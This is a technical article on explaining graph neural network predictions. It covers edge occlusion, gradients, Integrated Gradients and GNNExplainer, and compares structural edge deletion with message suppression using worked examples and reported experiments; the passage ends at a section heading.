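# Explaining Graph Neural Network Predictions by Influential Edges, Subgraphs and Paths

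## How a graph neural network makes a prediction, and what an explanation of it contains

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges, and each node has a list of numbers called its features. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the features give each atom's element. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) tested a GNN design on citation datasets, including Cora. In Cora, the nodes are 2,708 papers, the edges are 5,429 citations, and each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it.

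A GNN can predict something about a node, a pair of nodes or a whole graph. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each: sorting documents by topic, proposing which drug acts on which target, and estimating a molecule's properties without a slow laboratory experiment.

A graph neural network's prediction is hard to trace to particular inputs because it depends on features and edges together, mixed over several rounds. The trained weights are the same for every node, so inspecting them does not show which edges mattered for one output. An explainer takes a trained model and a prediction and tries to identify the edges, subgraph or paths on which the prediction depends.

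### One layer of message passing

A GNN works in layers, and each layer replaces every node's vector with a new one. Write $h_v^{(l)}$ for the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$, so that $h_v^{(0)}$ is simply the features of $v$. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split a layer into three steps:

$$m_{uv}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}\big(h_u^{(l-1)}, h_v^{(l-1)}, r_{uv}\big)$$

$$M_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{m_{uv}^{(l)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)$$

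$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(M_v^{(l)}, h_v^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Each neighbour $u$ of $v$ first sends a message, a vector computed from the current vectors of the two nodes and, if edges have types, the type $r_{uv}$. The layer then aggregates these messages into one vector and combines it with the old vector of $v$ to get the new one. Because a node's neighbours have no order, the aggregation must give the same result in any order, as sums, means and maxima do. Every node uses the same message, aggregation and combination functions. This sharing allows one trained model to run on graphs of any size and shape (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

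Designs differ mainly in how they weight the messages. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, takes a plain sum:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(l-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

Here MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number, fixed or learned, that sets how much weight the node's own vector gets. Every neighbour has weight 1. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it can separate neighbourhoods that a mean or a maximum cannot. For example, if one node has a red and a blue neighbour and another has two red and two blue, the mean and the maximum are each the same for both nodes, but the sum differs. A network built on means can therefore respond to the proportions among a node's neighbours but cannot count them, so an explanation based on it counting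 neighbours is wrong.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling scales each message by the degrees of the two nodes:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W h_u^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

$W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and $d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$, counting $u$ itself. Suppose $v$ has four neighbours, so $d_v = 5$. If a neighbour $u$ has no other edges, then $d_u = 2$ and its message has weight $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 5} \approx 0.316$. If $u$ has 49 edges, then $d_u = 50$ and its message has weight $1/\sqrt{50 \cdot 5} \approx 0.063$, a fifth as much.

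In the graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, the weights come from the node vectors:

$$e_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[W h_v \,\Vert\, W h_u]\big), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_{vk})}, \qquad h'_v = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u} \alpha_{vu} W h_u\Big)$$

The sums run over $v$ and its neighbours. The symbol $\Vert$ joins two vectors end to end, $\mathbf{a}$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and scales negative ones toward zero. The middle formula, a softmax, makes the weights around $v$ add up to 1.

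In a GIN layer, the weight on one edge does not depend on the other edges. In a GCN or a GAT it does, through the node degrees or the softmax respectively. This makes it harder to measure an edge's effect on the output by removing it, because the removal can also change the weights on other edges.

To classify a node, the model computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from the node's vector after the last layer. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the probability of the positive class is the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. To classify a whole graph, the model first pools the final vectors of all nodes into one vector, for instance by adding them.

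### Several layers, and the computation graph

Each layer moves information one step along an edge. With two layers, $v$ receives information from the neighbours of its neighbours, and after $L$ layers its vector depends on nodes up to $L$ hops away. $L$ is usually small. Kipf and Welling, for example, got their best results on three citation datasets with two or three layers.

Unrolling the layers of a network shows exactly what can affect a prediction. Suppose a two-layer network predicts something about node $v$ in a row of three nodes, $p - q - v$. The unrolled graph has one copy of each node per layer, but leaves out copies from which information can no longer reach the final copy of $v$. Each message is an arrow, and an arrow from a node to itself means that the node uses its own vector.

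| Layer | Node copies | Arrows arriving from the layer before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (features) | p, q, v | none |
| 1 | q, v | p→q, q→q, v→q, q→v, v→v |
| 2 (output) | v | q→v, v→v |

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition of the computation graph for an $L$-layer network's prediction at node $v$. Layer $\ell$ of this graph holds a copy of every node within $L-\ell$ hops of $v$, and every edge points from one layer to the next. The computation graph therefore has no cycles, even when the input graph does.

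The edge from $q$ to $v$ occurs once in the input and twice in the table. An edge that leads into the target node has a copy in every layer, while an edge further out has copies only in the earlier layers, because a message sent along it later would not reach $v$ before the last layer. The copies of an edge can affect the output differently. Suppose the network only adds, with no weights and no nonlinearity, and each node has a single feature $x$. Then layer 1 gives $q$ the value $x_p + x_q + x_v$ and gives $v$ the value $x_q + x_v$, and the output is their sum, $x_p + 2x_q + 2x_v$. Removing only the second-layer copy of q→v changes the output to $x_q + x_v$, which no longer includes $p$'s contribution. If only the first-layer copy is removed, the output is $x_p + x_q + 2x_v$, and $p$'s contribution is unchanged. A single score for the edge q→v combines these two effects.

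Each coefficient in that output is the number of walks from that input to $v$. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information travels from an input to the output, and nodes may repeat. In this example, five walks end at $v$: (p, q, v), (q, q, v), (q, v, v), (v, q, v) and (v, v, v). One starts at $p$, two at $q$ and two at $v$. The number of edge copies grows roughly in proportion to depth, but the number of walks grows exponentially. If every node has four neighbours and also uses its own vector, three layers give 125 walks to each node and six layers give 15,625.

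Ying and colleagues build on the fact that the computation graph and its features fully determine the prediction. An explainer can therefore ignore the rest of the input, which is nearly all of it in a large network of papers or people. GCN is a slight exception, because the weight on a message from one of the computation graph's outermost nodes depends on that node's degree, which includes edges outside the computation graph.

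### What an explainer explains, and the forms its answer takes

An explainer explains one prediction of a fixed, trained model. Such explainers are what He and colleagues call post-hoc, because they are applied after training, and instance-based, because they explain each prediction separately. Wrong predictions can be explained too, and their explanations are often more useful than those of correct ones. One reason Ying and colleagues give for wanting explanations is to find a model's systematic mistakes before deployment.

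A GAT already computes an attention weight for every edge, and these weights can be used as an explanation. Ying and colleagues object that an edge's weight is the same whichever node's prediction is being explained, although the edge can be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. It is also unclear which weight to use, because a GAT has separate weights in each layer, usually several sets of them, and in a graph with cycles the same node can be both a one-hop and a two-hop neighbour of the target. When Ying and colleagues used attention as a baseline, they averaged the weights over the layers.

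The simplest explanation gives each edge a score. The scores can apply to the edges of the input graph or, more finely, to the copies of those edges in the computation graph. Some explainers learn the scores as an edge mask, which assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1 that scales how much of that edge the model receives.

An explanation can also take the form of a subgraph. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2025) defines an explanation as the subgraph and node features that most influence the prediction, subject to a size limit. The limit is essential because the complete computation graph always reproduces the prediction but explains nothing. Keeping the highest-scoring edges also produces a subgraph, but this treats each edge's contribution as independent of the others. Ying and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails,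 in which an edge matters only when another path closes a cycle with it. Neither the edge nor the path has much effect without the other, so adding up their separate contributions cannot capture their joint effect.

Walks are the remaining form of explanation, and the only one that shows the route. For example, a network trained by He and colleagues predicts how many steps separate a node from an infected one. A good explanation of its prediction gives the chain of infection in order, whereas a set of high-scoring edges would leave the reader to reassemble the chain. How to assign each walk its relevance, meaning its share of the output, is a separate problem.

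### The four-neighbour example

A very small model is enough to make most of these ideas exact. Node $v$ has four neighbours, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The network has one layer, adds up the incoming messages, and uses neither a bias nor the node's own vector. The messages are single numbers:

| Neighbour | Message to v |
|---|---|
| a | +2 |
| b | +1 |
| c | −1 |
| d | 0 |

The logit is $2 + 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$, and the probability of the positive class is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The model predicts the positive class whenever the logit is above zero, which means the probability is above one half. Edge $a$ is strong evidence for the prediction, $b$ is weaker evidence for it, $c$ is evidence against it, and $d$ makes no difference. Because everything in this four-neighbour example is visible, one can work out by hand what any explainer should return. He and colleagues prove their first results in this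 one-layer setting. They also train a network of this kind to tell whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, using graphs of 2,000 nodes in which ten are red, ten are blue and the rest are gray.

### What makes an explanation a good one

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) holds that a good explanation is both sufficient and necessary. An explanatory subgraph is sufficient if it alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. The terms come from logic. If $S$ implies $N$, then $S$ is a sufficient condition for $N$, and $N$ is a necessary condition for $S$.

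In the four-neighbour example, keeping only edge $b$ gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.731. The class is still positive, so $b$ is sufficient for the class. Removing only $b$ also gives a logit of 1, so the class stays positive and $b$ is not necessary. The pair $\{a, b\}$ is both sufficient and necessary, because keeping only the pair gives a logit of 3, while removing it lowers the logit to −1 and flips the class.

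Whether an edge is necessary depends on what counts as a change in the prediction. Removing $b$ does not change the predicted class but lowers its probability from 0.881 to 0.731, so $b$ is somewhat necessary if necessity is measured by probability. *A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning* (2024) measures it that way, as the average fall in probability. Whether an edge is sufficient depends on which other edges are removed. Edge $b$ preserves the class when all the other edges are removed, but if only $a$ is removed, $b$ and $c$ cancel and the logit is 0. If $a$ is kept, removing any one of the other three edges leaves the logit at 1 or more. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) treats both necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree, measured over many possible perturbations. Necessity, for example, reaches 1 only if every perturbation of the explanation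 changes the prediction.

Part of a graph can have either property without the other. If a model calls a molecule toxic whenever it contains at least one group of a certain kind, and a molecule contains two such groups, then either group is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the cycle described by Ying and colleagues, each part is necessary and none is sufficient. The plain sum with its threshold at zero cannot produce this second pattern, because removing a set of edges makes the logit negative only if those edges add up to more than 2, which makes them sufficient on their own.

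Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and it has two parts, sufficiency and necessity. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* defines the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that is zero whenever either part is zero. Under this definition, the smallest subgraph that suffices for a prediction can have zero faithfulness, and the paper proves that this happens on some tasks. Such an explanation is true but incomplete. A reader who took one of the two toxic groups to be the whole reason for the prediction would wrongly expect the model to classify the molecule as safe once that group was removed.

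Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the structure people expect to matter. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, defines it as how convincing an explanation is to humans and warns against confusing it with faithfulness. The paper argues that when an explanation has legal consequences, the worst case may be one that convinces people but misdescribes the model.

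In chemistry, it is easy to confuse an explanation that matches known science with one that reflects how the model works. Ying and colleagues trained a GNN on 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, then looked for the part of a molecule behind the model's prediction. In the examples they show, their explainer picked out a carbon ring together with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic. This is useful to chemists because it identifies a group of atoms they could try to replace. The match with known chemistry makes the explanation plausible, but it is weaker evidence about the model, which may have learned some other regularity in the same molecules. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that score explanations by agreement with a known answer for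 this reason. They argue that an explanation has to reflect the model's behaviour, and the model may have learned patterns that differ from the ones people had in mind. They also find no consensus yet on what a good graph explanation is. A direct test for the NO₂ group is to remove it from the molecule, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes.

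## Removing an edge and measuring what changes

The removal test that shows whether a model relied on an NO₂ group also works for a single edge. Pick one number that the model computes, such as the logit of the predicted class, and call it $f(G)$. Then take out the edge $e$, run the model again and subtract:

$$\mathrm{Occ}(e) = f(G) - f(G \setminus e)$$

This score is the edge's occlusion. It is positive if the edge supported the class and negative if the edge counted against it. In the four-neighbour example, where the logit is 2 and the probability 0.881, occlusion gives:

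| Edge | Message | Logit without the edge | Occlusion, on the logit | Occlusion, on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0.381 |
| b | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.150 |
| c | −1 | 3 | −1 | −0.072 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion exactly recovers every message from the change in the logit, because this network only adds messages. The scores for $b$ and $c$ no longer cancel when we measure the change in the probability instead, although their messages are equal and opposite.

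Occlusion runs the model once on the intact graph and once more for each edge removed. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, count this computation among the drawbacks of all methods that perturb one input at a time. A molecule with 30 bonds needs only 31 runs, but a node whose computation graph has 10,000 edges needs 10,001.

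### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Derivatives are cheaper. Give each edge a weight $\omega_e$, equal to 1 in the original graph, and ask how fast the output changes as that weight moves:

$$\mathrm{Grad}(e) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_e}\bigg|_{\omega = 1}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this edge gradient for all edges. In the four-neighbour example, the logit is $2\omega_a + \omega_b - \omega_c$, so the gradients are 2, 1, −1 and 0, the same as the occlusion scores.

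He and colleagues prove that the two scores agree in a linear network of any depth, provided one scores a single layer's copy of an edge at a time. For the edge as a whole they can differ even without any nonlinearity. Take the row $p - q - v$ again, with two layers that only add and every feature equal to 1. If $\omega_1$ is the weight of the edge between $p$ and $q$, and $\omega_2$ the weight of the edge between $q$ and $v$ in both directions, the output is

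$$z = 1 + 2\omega_2 + \omega_1\omega_2 + \omega_2^2$$

which is 5 when both weights are 1. The squared term is the walk (v, q, v), which crosses the second edge and comes back. Deleting that edge lowers the output from 5 to 1, so its occlusion is 4. Its gradient is $2 + \omega_1 + 2\omega_2 = 5$, because the gradient counts the returning walk twice.

Nonlinear networks add a larger problem, because a gradient describes a tiny change near full weight, whereas a deletion takes the weight to zero, and the slope may change on the way. He and colleagues measured how often the slope changes sign by lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, in GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers. The sign changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, but for almost all edges in graph classification. The sign of the gradient is therefore weak evidence of how deleting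 a bond would affect a prediction about a whole molecule.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over the whole way from nothing to the full input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it for any input and any starting point, which they call the baseline. For edges, the usual baseline is a graph in which every weight is 0, and all weights rise together:

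$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_e}\bigg|_{\text{all } \omega = \alpha} d\alpha$$

The Integrated Gradients scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to $f(\text{all edges}) - f(\text{no edges})$. In the row of three nodes, the edge between $p$ and $q$ gets 0.5 and the edge between $q$ and $v$ gets 3.5. These sum to 4, which is how far the output falls when both edges are removed. The occlusion scores are 1 and 4, which sum to 5, because the contribution of $p$ needs both edges to reach $v$ and occlusion counts it in full for each edge. Integrated Gradients splits that contribution between the two edges.

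In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward run. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking this every time. Edges can need more steps. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) needed between 100 and 6,400 to reach the same tolerance on their graph models. But the number of steps does not automatically grow with the number of edges, so Integrated Gradients can take less computation than occlusion on a large neighbourhood.

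Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero. A graph without edges carries no signal from edges, but its output is often not near zero because each node still has its own features. In the row of three nodes, the output without edges is 1, so the edge scores account only for what the edges add to that.

In an early application to molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues used the method on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. They scored both atoms and pairs of atoms. In one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46% of the prediction, and all other pairs together contributed −3%. In a variant of the network, several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. A design flaw kept the variant from fully mixing the information about atoms with the information about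 pairs, so it treated atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds alike.

### Redundant edges

Scores for single edges can fail completely when two edges do the same job. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the edge is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

The output is 1 if at least one edge is present and 0 if neither is. This matches the toxic molecule in the previous section, where either of two groups is enough to make the molecule toxic. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same function to show how perturbation and gradient methods both fail. With both edges present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has an occlusion score of 0. The gradients are also 0, because the ReLU is flat there. Taken literally, these scores imply that neither edge matters, but removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

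Integrated Gradients gives each edge a score of 1/2. As the two edge weights rise together from 0, the output rises from 0 to 1 by the time both weights reach 1/2, then stays at 1. The slope with respect to each weight is 1 over the first half of this path and 0 over the second, so integrating it gives each edge 1/2. The two scores add up to the full change of 1.

This is an improvement, but it hides something too. Compare the opposite case, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where the output is 1 only if both edges are present:

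| Output, with both edges present | Occlusion of a and b | Gradient of a and b | Integrated Gradients of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either edge is enough | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both edges are needed | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Integrated Gradients does not distinguish the two cases. Occlusion does, but it gives no credit in one and double credit in the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between inputs.

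One method advertises itself as a way out of the flat region. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EiG-Search*, score a set of edges $E_t$ by the slope of the straight line between the model's output with those edges and its output with their weights set to a baseline:

$$s(E_t) = \frac{f(A) - f(A^t)}{|A - A^t|}$$

Here $A$ is the table of edge weights and $A^t$ is the same table with the edges in $E_t$ set to the baseline. They call this a linear gradient and argue that it does not saturate, because it takes one large step. He and colleagues point out that in ordinary use, with a single edge, an unweighted graph and a baseline of zero, the denominator is 1 and the score equals the occlusion score for any model. It therefore gives both redundant edges a score of 0. The formula detects the redundancy only if $E_t$ contains both edges.

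Lu and colleagues also report that their score gave better explanations than Integrated Gradients, which did slightly worse than plain gradient methods in their tests. They suggest that the causes are the path along which the weights rise and the separate scores that Integrated Gradients gives to the two directions of an undirected edge. The comparison may also have favoured their score, because the tests judge an explanation partly by deleting its edges, which is also how the score is calculated.

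Testing sets of edges instead of single edges solves the problem in principle, but 20 edges have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. Some explainers search for subgraphs, and others use Shapley values, which average an edge's effect over many such sets. Both are attempts to avoid running the model on every subset.

### Deleting an edge or suppressing its message

The example networks so far only add messages, so removing an edge has had one meaning. If $v$ instead averages its four messages, the logit is $(2 + 1 - 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5$, and two kinds of removal give different results. Structural deletion removes an edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure. Deleting the edge from $d$ leaves three messages and raises the logit to $2/3 \approx 0.667$, so the edge counts as evidence against the prediction. Message suppression sets the edge's message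 to zero and keeps the rest of the computation unchanged. The message from $d$ is already zero, so the logit stays at 0.5 and the edge counts as irrelevant.

| Edge | Message | Occlusion by structural deletion | Occlusion by message suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | +1 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| c | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| d | 0 | −0.167 | 0 |

Under suppression, each score is the message divided by four, while under deletion it is one third of the message minus the average. The deletion score therefore shows whether a neighbour raises or lowers the average, and a neighbour whose message is zero lowers it.

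A GCN behaves similarly. In the previous section's example, the message to $v$ from a neighbour with no other edges had weight $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 5} \approx 0.316$. Deleting another of $v$'s edges raises that weight to $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4} \approx 0.354$, whereas suppressing that edge leaves the weight unchanged.

Software defaults often determine this choice without the user noticing. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, part of a widely used library for GNNs, the default routine suppresses messages by multiplying each finished message by its value in the edge mask. It never masks the messages that a node sends to itself. Someone who explains a GCN with these defaults and then checks the result by deleting edges has used both kinds of removal without deciding to. The library's code for GraphMask, an explainer that works layer by layer, uses another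 kind of removal, which substitutes a replacement vector for the removed message instead of zero.

### When the two removals agree

Di Mauro and colleagues worked out when the choice makes no difference. They write a layer as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathfrak{A}_{(u,v) \in E}\big[c_{uv}\,\psi(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)})\big]\Big)$$

where $\psi$ computes the message, $c_{uv}$ is the weight on it, $\mathfrak{A}$ aggregates the weighted messages and $\phi$ combines the result with the node's old vector. Two properties matter:

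- The aggregation *absorbs zero* if adding messages of zero never changes its value. A sum does this. A mean does not, because the zeros still count in the denominator.
- The weights are *edge-set free* if deleting some edges never changes the weight on a surviving one. The weights in a GIN qualify. Those in a GCN or a GAT do not, because of the degrees and the softmax.

If every layer has both properties and the prediction depends only on the final node vectors, structural deletion and message suppression give the same output for every graph, every setting of the model's parameters and every set of removed edges. The proof is by induction over the layers. Both versions start from the same features. If the node vectors agree before a layer, the surviving messages also agree. The weighted messages then agree because the weights are edge-set free, and the extra zeros under suppression have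 no effect, so the node vectors agree after the layer.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A layer that multiplies each message by the number of neighbours and then takes the average violates both conditions, but this average equals the sum of the original messages, so the two removals give the same result.

When the aggregation is a sum, the gap at the first layer has an exact formula. If $U$ is the set of removed edges, the aggregate at $v$ under deletion minus the aggregate under suppression is

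$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u, x_v)$$

The sum runs only over the surviving edges, because a removed edge contributes nothing whether it is deleted or has its message set to zero. The averaging example fits the formula if the average is written as a sum with weights of 1/4, which become 1/3 when one edge is deleted. Deleting $d$ gives $(1/3 - 1/4)(2 + 1 - 1) = 0.167$, the difference found above. Deleting $a$ instead leaves the messages 1, −1 and 0. Each weight changes by the same amount as before, but the effects cancel and the gap is zero. A large change in the weights therefore does not always produce a large gap in the output.

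To test whether real architectures violate the conditions, Di Mauro and colleagues ran untrained models on a small irregular graph and tried removing every possible set of edges. The largest difference in the logit was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, a later version of GAT. For GraphSAGE, which can use different aggregations, the largest difference was 0 with a sum and 0.410 with a mean and the same parameters.

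### How much the choice matters in trained models

An explainer removes or weakens edges to rank them, and an evaluator removes edges to test the ranking. Both steps can use either kind of removal. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients to build two rankings for each prediction, and tested each ranking with both kinds of removal. The structural ranking applies edge weights before the model computes its degree normalisation or attention, while the message ranking multiplies the finished messages by them.

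The test removes the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and records how far the logit of the originally predicted class has fallen each time. The area under this curve is the deletion area. A larger area means that the logit is more sensitive to removing the top-ranked edges. Write $F_{SM}$ for the area of a ranking built by structural deletion and tested by message suppression, and name the other three combinations in the same way. The comparisons are

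$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

$C_S$ is the advantage of the structural ranking when the test deletes edges, and $C_M$ is the advantage of the message ranking when the test suppresses messages. The interaction $D$ is positive if the structural ranking does relatively better when the test deletes edges than when it suppresses messages. $D$ can be positive even if one ranking wins both tests, so Di Mauro and colleagues define a stricter outcome, matched superiority, in which $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive.

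The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real. The researchers ran GIN and GCN on all nine and GATv2 on four, which made 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination they trained 40 models, with two to five layers and ten random seeds at each depth, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. They left out the GCN and GATv2 results for Tox21, a toxicity dataset, because its models had learned almost nothing. That left nine combinations with GIN, eight with GCN and three with GATv2.

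GIN served as a control because the theory predicts no difference between the two tests for it. The largest difference on any GIN combination was 0.0000093 on the logit, which is rounding error. A programming mistake is therefore unlikely to have produced the differences in the other architectures.

For those, the interaction was positive in 10 of 11 combinations and matched superiority held in nine. In all ten positive cases, every one of the ten seeds agreed on the sign. Some of the results on the logit:

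| Dataset and architecture | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

The two exceptions are Synth-Dist and BA-2Motifs. In Synth-Dist, each graph contains two identical house-shaped groups of nodes, and the label depends on how far apart they are. The interaction is strongly positive, but the message ranking also scores slightly better when the test deletes edges. In BA-2Motifs, where the label depends on whether a random graph has a house or a five-node cycle attached, the average interaction is indistinguishable from zero. The interaction was +0.43 with two layers and −0.92 with four, so the average doesn't describe any particular depth well.

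A benchmark that only deletes edges will thus tend to favour explainers that work by structural deletion, at least for these architectures. Di Mauro and colleagues do not conclude that either removal is correct or that a larger area makes a better explanation. The area measures how sensitive the output is to a particular intervention, not whether the ranking has found the structure people expected or a real-world cause.

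They also tested GNNExplainer, which learns an edge mask by optimisation. They took rankings from its PyTorch Geometric version, which suppresses messages, and tested each ranking by both kinds of removal. On the logit, the deletion area differed clearly in seven of 11 combinations; it was larger under suppression in five and under deletion in two. They then built a structural version of the explainer and tested both versions' rankings by both kinds of removal. Matched superiority held in only four combinations. This evidence is weaker than that for Integrated Gradients. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave a quite different ranking, and a pilot with up to 1,600 rounds of optimisation, instead of the 100 used here, did not make the rankings stable. The researchers call this part exploratory.

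The main result is limited to graph classification. All three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so the experiments can't separate the effect of attention from that of chemistry. The intervals are approximate because there were ten seeds. The researchers chose the logit as their main measure after an earlier run that they discarded, but before they saw the results of the final design. The completeness check on Integrated Gradients confirms only that the scores have the right sum, so the scores of individual edges could still be wrong.

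### What to decide before explaining

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. It concludes that every method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they rely on. For edges, researchers have four decisions to make before they can compute a score.

The **target class** is usually the class that the model predicts on the intact graph, and it has to stay fixed when edges are removed. In the four-neighbour example, removing $a$ and $b$ lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.881 to 0.269, a drop of 0.612. Code that switches to the newly predicted class would use its probability, 0.731, and report a drop of only 0.150.

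With several classes, evidence for one need not be evidence against another. He et al. trained a network to tell whether a node had more red, blue or green neighbours. The gradients of the red logit did not give negative scores to edges from other colours, although they had when there were only two classes, because the network could now collect the evidence for each colour separately. Explaining why the answer was red rather than blue therefore requires scoring the difference between the red and blue logits.

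**Logit or probability.** Near 0 and 1, the probability can change very little even when the logit changes a lot. If every message in the four-neighbour example were five times as large, removing $b$ would lower the logit from 10 to 5, but the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. With more than two classes, an edge can also change the target's probability by changing another class's logit. Mixing the two measures is common. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) divides up the logit but tests the result on the probability. The choice of measure can change the outcome of a comparison. In the experiments of Di Mauro and colleagues, BA-2Motifs showed a clear interaction, with matched superiority, on the probability but no clear interaction on the logit.

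**One direction of an edge or both.** GNN software stores an undirected edge as two directed edges, so removing one leaves the other in place. In the row of three nodes, removing only the direction from $q$ to $v$ lowers the output by 4, and removing only the direction from $v$ to $q$ lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 4, not 5, because the walk $(v, q, v)$ uses both directions and is therefore lost in either single removal. Removing only one direction of a chemical bond makes little sense. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored and removed both directions together, the interaction was positive and matched superiority held in all 11 combinations.

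Edge direction carries meaning in some graphs, such as those of payments or citations, but many pipelines discard it during data preparation by adding the reverse of every edge. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* compares this practice with keeping the directions. On a synthetic dataset in which directed edges join two random graphs, keeping directions raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.793 to 0.914. AUC measures how reliably the edges of the known answer rank above the others, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the undirected BA-Shapes dataset, the corresponding scores were 0.925 and 0.926. Keeping directions also improved most, but not all, of the results on five real networks.

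The paper also argues that the best directed subgraph of a given size carries at least as much information about the labels as the best one after symmetrisation. The last step of the printed proof has a reversed sign, but the idea is sound because the symmetrised subgraph can be computed from the directed one and so cannot contain more information. Training on directed data produces a different model, so some of the gain in the experiments may come from what that model learned rather than from how the explainer treated it.

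The best way to remove an edge depends on the question. A chemist who asks whether a molecule would still count as toxic without a certain bond is asking about a different graph. Structural deletion answers that question, though the new graph may represent a molecule that could not exist. An investigator who asks whether a fraud model used the information passed along a certain payment is asking about the computation on the existing graph. Message suppression fits that question better, though it can put the model into internal states that never occurred in training. If the question doesn't determine which method to use, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both and reporting both results.

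## Learning an edge mask that maximises mutual information

Occlusion tests one edge at a time, and testing every set of edges would take too much computation. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, weakens all the edges at once. It gives each edge an adjustable weight and uses gradient descent to look for a small part of the graph on which the model still makes the same prediction. Several later explainers adopted its objective, as He and colleagues note. A series of approximations reduces this information-theoretic objective to a simple loss, and some of them change what the scores mean.

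### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

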